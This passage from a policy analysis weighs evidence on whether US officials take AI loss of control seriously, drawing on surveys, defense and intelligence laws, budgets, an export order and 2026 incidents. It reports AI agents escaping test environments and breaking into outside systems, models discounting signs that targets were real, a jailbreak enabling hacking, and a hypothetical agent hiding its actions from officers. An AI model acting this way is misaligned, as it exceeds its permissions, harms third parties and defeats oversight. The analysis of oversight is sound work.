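Shanahan doesn't give one in the survey's foreword either, but he and Reiner call the results "not comforting" and write that the people closest to the technology can't agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. Shanahan and Reiner also tell AI companies that the uncertainty is larger than the companies have publicly admitted. This is good evidence that at least one retired general takes the subject seriously, though he isn't a randomly chosen one. He had also spoken at a workshop that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the policy military and technology fields* describes.

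The foreword's lesson from the Pentagon's experience of fielding military AI is about faulty machines. Algorithms failed where data were dirtiest, testing fell short and stakes were highest. Shanahan and Reiner recommend much better testing inside and outside government, a remedy that would suit someone who worried only about malfunctions.

### Why the answers and the documents differ

The survey and the documents may differ partly because they reflect different people's views. The respondents were mostly AI policy specialists, many outside government, while a national strategy needs approval from offices that rarely think about AI. The vague survey question may also explain part of the gap. If respondents were thinking of an agent that exceeds its permissions, their 33 percent figure is roughly consistent with official calls for controllable systems.

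The clearance process could explain the rest. On the intelligence agencies' standard scale, 15 percent is "very unlikely", 33 percent is "unlikely" and 75 percent is "likely". If analysts disagreed as widely as these respondents, no single term would cover even the middle half of their estimates. A drafter who needed everyone's approval might well write that human control is "essential", as the agencies did in March 2026, and leave out the likelihood. The missing estimate would then reflect disagreement rather than a shared belief that the risk is negligible.

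A fourth possibility is that officials hold back in public because alarming statements could damage their credibility or contradict their government's policy. The institute sees a similar gap on regulation, where it says strong anonymous support hasn't led to broad public calls for mandatory rules. Its evidence is thin, since the 93 percent in favor comes from the 42 people in the cybersecurity section and combines three kinds of standard. But if officials are also quiet about cybersecurity rules, their silence about rogue AI doesn't necessarily mean they find the idea embarrassing. Anonymous answers also have a drawback, because respondents don't have to defend them or spend money on them.

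Most of the gap probably arises because the survey and the documents reflect different people's views and because the survey question was vague, since the survey report contains evidence of both. Clearance better explains why no agency has published even a low estimate. The institute has invited other researchers to analyze its data, and a useful first step would be to separate serving officials from everyone else. If serving officials also gave a median near 33 percent, it would be much harder to argue that the worry is concentrated among people who have left government.

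## Checking the documents against spending, offices and responses to incidents

A survey respondent who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 33 percent doesn't have to spend anything to prevent it, but agencies have to choose where to put money and staff. In 2026 they also had to respond when AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems. These choices can show which dangers officials take seriously, but only if officials worried about other dangers would have chosen differently.

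### Why costly actions reveal more than words

A costly signal of a belief is an action burdensome enough that someone without the belief would be unlikely to take it. The political scientist James Fearon, who did much to develop the idea, described two ways for leaders to make their intentions credible in a 1997 article. They can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.

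Suppose a program to detect and stop rogue AI agents would cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage if such agents ever escaped. An official who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of an escape expects the program to save $50 million, and funds it. An official who puts the chance at 0.5 percent expects it to save only $5 million, and doesn't. Whether an official funds the program therefore indicates which estimate they hold.

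If the program would also save another $20 million by catching human hackers, the second official expects savings of $25 million and funds it too. Their funding decisions no longer show which of them fears rogue agents. Most American spending on AI security is hard to interpret for this reason.

The leaders Fearon describes also bear the costs they impose, whereas officials spend public money. An agency that spends money on one thing gives up whatever else it could have bought, so it gives up nothing if Congress adds $10 million for that specific purpose. The time senior officials give to an issue can reveal more about their views than spending does, and so can the disruption they accept, as when an agency takes a useful system offline.

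Budgets also reflect lobbying, habit and the wish for better tools. ARI, an advocacy group, promotes the 2026 defense authorization act's provision on advanced AI as preparation for "tomorrow's AI risks", and takes some credit for getting at least one provision through the final negotiations. A program that outsiders lobbied for may reflect their concerns more than those of defense officials. Research on understanding AI models also has an obvious military use. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, largely so that people would know when to trust their machines.

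### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the 2026 defense authorization act, which became law on December 18, 2025, required the defense secretary to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee is about as senior as a Pentagon group can be without the secretary. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the department's chief AI officer.

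AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists the committee's duties. The committee must write a policy on adopting, governing and reducing the risks of AI systems more advanced than any that exist today, including AGI. It must also consider how commanders will continue to oversee their missions and how people could "override" AI through technical or other controls.

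The override clause is the closest the section comes to addressing loss of control, but concern about an ordinary fault would justify it just as well as concern about a system that resists its operators. The threats the law mentions are adversaries' uses of AI. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress went further in focusing on adversaries and called for "counter-artificial general intelligence strategies" against other countries.

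Congress ordered the Pentagon to create the committee, so its creation would be almost no evidence of what Pentagon leaders believe, though how they run it could be much better evidence. The law requires only a meeting every three months and a report by January 31, 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, calculate that the committee might meet three or four times before then. It has no staff or budget of its own, and they warn that its busy members may send subordinates.

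Basumallik and colleagues report that, as of June 30, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had met the April deadline or held a first meeting. The law doesn't require it to announce either, so this silence is very weak evidence of indifference. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing on plans for the committee. Banks suggested topics about AI competition with China, which is another sign of what the committee's supporters in Congress want from it.

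Section 1533 of the same act set up a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists performance, testing, security and the department's ethical principles among the subjects of the team's framework. The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the assessments aren't due until January 2028. The assessments must cover systems with at least 500 users a year. An experimental agent used by 20 people could therefore go unassessed, even though it might be the most likely to behave unexpectedly.

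### Offices that test and secure AI

Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to the companies' major models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't cover every leading developer. Under the June 2026 executive order on AI, the NSA leads classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the center, has a mostly consultative role.

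The NSA's AI Security Center has a firmer position because Congress wrote it into law. Its duties concern outside threats, and Section 6601 of the 2026 defense act directs it to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other states, according to Lawfare. That work could also make it harder for a model to copy its own weights to outside systems. But concern about China would lead officials to fund it even if they had never thought about AI escaping.

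The Pentagon also has an office for the responsible use of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that leaders who took loss of control seriously would leave the office this short of staff, and a 40 percent chance that other leaders would. The likelihood ratio would be 0.5, and a reader who began with a 30 percent probability that the leaders took it seriously would drop to about 18 percent. That drop is probably too large, because the office deals with much besides loss of control, and the Pentagon froze most civilian hiring in 2025, which would have left vacancies whatever its leaders thought. Still, they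 could have made an exception for seven posts if they had considered the work urgent.

### The intelligence bills for 2026 and 2027

The Senate Intelligence Committee's yearly authorization bills show what senators who receive classified briefings want the agencies to work on. The committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes five sections on AI. One would have the NSA's center build a research test-bed with leading AI companies, and the others cover topics including buying AI and overseeing high-impact systems.

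The next year's bill has a title on AI, with 11 sections. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) doesn't mention misalignment or loss of control in describing any of these sections. About five mainly concern security and foreign threats, including one that would create a three-year pilot for sharing intelligence with AI developers. The rest mainly concern the agencies' own use of AI, including in choosing targets for lethal strikes.

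Three sections come fairly close to the subject:

- Section 703 calls for guidance on AI agents and a review of whether the agencies adequately manage the information those agents can reach.
- Section 707 orders research on how the agencies' use of AI could lead to inadvertent escalation.
- Section 708 orders research on "novel dynamics" that might arise when adversaries' AI systems interact with the agencies' own.

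An official who feared misaligned agents would want all three. But limits on what an agent can read also protect secrets from spies, and people could escalate inadvertently because they trusted a wrong answer. Elsewhere in the report, the committee asks for a strategy to exchange threat information with AI companies. It lists five kinds of information to seek from them, all about foreign countries or foreign entities, so the list wouldn't cover a company's discovery that its own model had deceived its staff.

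The committee approved the 2027 bill on May 20, 2026, before the summer's incidents became public, so it can't show how senators reacted to them. The bill also isn't direct evidence of what the agencies think, because Congress is outside the national security establishment.

The bills contain very little detail about spending. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in both years, but the amounts for individual activities are in a classified schedule. An agency could be spending $100 million on controlling AI agents, and outsiders would be unable to find out.

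### How adoption compares

Published figures for spending on AI adoption are easier to find. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. That is more than 1,000 times the maximum of $10 million that Congress allotted in 2024 to the AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The gap between the two sums partly reflects what they buy. Drones are expensive, while a testing office mainly needs salaries and computing power. The figures also come from different years and departments. A fairer comparison would be between the Pentagon's spending on AI agents and its spending on monitoring them, but published budgets rarely separate the two.

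Deals and offices reflect the same priorities as spending. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House. The Pentagon also set up a task force to speed up the use of GenAI.mil, its AI platform. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the team was already streamlining work for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division.

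This is strong evidence that Pentagon leaders want AI quickly, but weaker evidence that they aren't worried about controlling it, since many people who fear the technology fear a Chinese lead more. A missing budget line is also weak evidence that the administration isn't worried about a problem. The June executive order relied on existing funds even for defense against AI-enabled hacking, its main subject. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for 2027 for the new clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities.

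### Why the government cut off two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order might be read as evidence that the government fears AI escaping control, because it forced an American company to shut down its best systems.

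Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order, both about foreign access. One was a power to restrict exports of emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an "unacceptable risk" that the models would end up serving military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a more specific explanation, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safety rules. He said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models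 could also find.

Both accounts describe misuse, since a jailbroken model does what its user asks despite its developer's efforts to prevent it. The remedy, keeping foreigners out, also fits a worry about misuse. It might stop a Chinese spy from using the model to hack, but it would do little about a model with its own goals, which would be just as dangerous with an American user.

The order still suggests that officials took AI-enabled hacking seriously. It disrupted a leading company in an industry the administration wanted to promote, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Officials would have been less likely to risk that if they had thought the threat was hype.

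Hostility to Anthropic could also partly explain the order. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But on June 26, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. This makes it more likely that officials were worried about hacking, and not only hostile to Anthropic.

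The government lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reports. Given the grounds for the order, Lutnick more likely meant that the model no longer endangered national security than that officials had tested it for misalignment, as an AI researcher might assume.

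### The incidents of 2026

The break-ins that became public between July and October are a better test, because nobody had told the agents to attack those systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

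An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June. The government didn't learn of it until September, so the breach can't explain the directives President Trump signed in June.

These events were mild losses of control, closest to what Stix and colleagues call deviation, because people could still stop the agents. They were still failures of control over AI rather than ordinary cybercrime. In its September assessment of its own four cases, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but the models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

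Officials had at least three ways to describe such an event. Calling it hacking would mean treating it as an attack and looking for a culprit. Calling it negligence would mean blaming the company for poor safeguards. Calling it loss of control would mean acknowledging that the system itself had done something its operators didn't want. The choice affects who responds, since police, regulators and emergency planners have different jobs.

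Information Age reported in November that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". That sounds more like a complaint about a company than a warning about AI. People also had a reason to see negligence. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times had reported that OpenAI executives dismissed safety concerns that people inside the company raised months before its agents broke into other organizations' systems.

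British officials came closest to describing the problem as loss of control. The Cabinet Office's October statement, co-issued by the National Cyber Security Centre, used that phrase and described work on responding to AI agent incidents.

The most visible response in the United States came on September 29, when President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies should have: internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise everything. The controls should monitor a model's "alignment" as well as its abilities, and companies should ensure that models don't hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".

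That last phrase is about misalignment, not misuse, because it concerns what developers intended. It is among the plainest language on the subject in any text Trump has signed. But the accord requires very little of the government. It is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The companies also have to pay for the auditors.

A president who thought rogue AI was nonsense might also have wanted an agreement like this after months of bad headlines. If the agreement had a 60 percent chance of appearing when the White House took loss of control seriously and a 40 percent chance when it didn't, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5. That would raise a reader's estimate that the White House took the risk seriously from 30 percent to 39 percent. The estimate would apply to Trump's advisers rather than the security agencies, because there is little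 sign of how much the agencies contributed to the text.

A few days later, on October 4, Trump gave the intelligence agencies a formal role by announcing a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also belong to it. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the force's job is to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

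Putting Clayton, the country's top intelligence official, in charge could mean that the White House now sees misbehaving AI as a security threat. But he also used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the finance industry's self-regulatory bodies, so he would be a natural choice to oversee one for AI whatever the intelligence agencies thought of the threat.

The force's name doesn't show what officials expect from AI, because on the day of the accord Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A later document that warns of "risks from super intelligence" may therefore be about chatbots. Searches of government texts for "artificial intelligence" will also start to miss relevant passages.

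Other responses may not be public. The FBI often investigates intrusions for months before announcing anything, and the NSA usually briefs officials in private. A lack of prosecutions would also be weak evidence of how officials view these incidents. US computer crime law generally requires that someone intentionally entered a system without permission, and in these cases it is hard to say who that would be.

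### Actions that would separate the explanations

The table sets out how well the main actions distinguish a fear of misalignment from other worries.

| Action | Who bears most of the cost | Main purpose on record | Would officials unworried about misalignment do it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Senior Pentagon officials, in time | Plan for advanced AI and for adversaries' use of it | Yes, because the law requires it |
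| NSA guidance on securing AI | NSA | Prevent foreign theft and sabotage | Yes |
| Order against Anthropic | Anthropic and its customers | Keep hacking tools from foreigners | Yes |
| White House accord | AI companies | Monitor alignment and prevent unintended hacking, among other risks | Probably, after a scandal |
| Super Intelligence Force | Senior officials, in time | Carry out the accord | Probably |
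| British planning for AI agent incidents | Cabinet Office and security agencies | Respond to AI that evades oversight | Less likely |

The supplier clause in Trump's June memorandum belongs with the first three rows, because a government that fully trusted its AI would still want to stop vendors from switching it off.

An action is strong evidence that officials take loss of control seriously if it would be a waste of money unless AI might act against its operators. One example would be funding tests of whether a model tries to escape when nobody has asked it to. Funding tests of hacking ability isn't strong evidence, because those tests are worth running even if the only danger is human hackers. Limits on what an agency's own AI agents may do without approval would be fairly good evidence, though careful managers impose similar limits on new employees.

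The strongest evidence that leaders take loss of control seriously would be an agency giving up something it wanted. Suppose the Pentagon removed a trusted American company's AI agent from a classified network because the agent had hidden its actions from officers. Concerns about foreign theft, hackers or unreliable suppliers would not explain that decision. If leaders who took loss of control seriously had a 20 percent chance of doing this in a given year, and other leaders had a 2 percent chance, the likelihood ratio would be 10. A reader who had put the chance that leaders took the risk seriously at 30 percent would raise it to 81 percent. Hearing of no such removal that year would lower the estimate from 30 percent to only about 26 percent, and the drop would be smaller if the Pentagon would keep a removal secret.

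The steering committee's report may provide something similar in writing. By law, it must cover the money, people and infrastructure that advanced AI will require and people's ability to override the AI, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. A specific sum for keeping the department's own AI agents under control, taken from programs its leaders value, would be much better evidence than another promise of human oversight.
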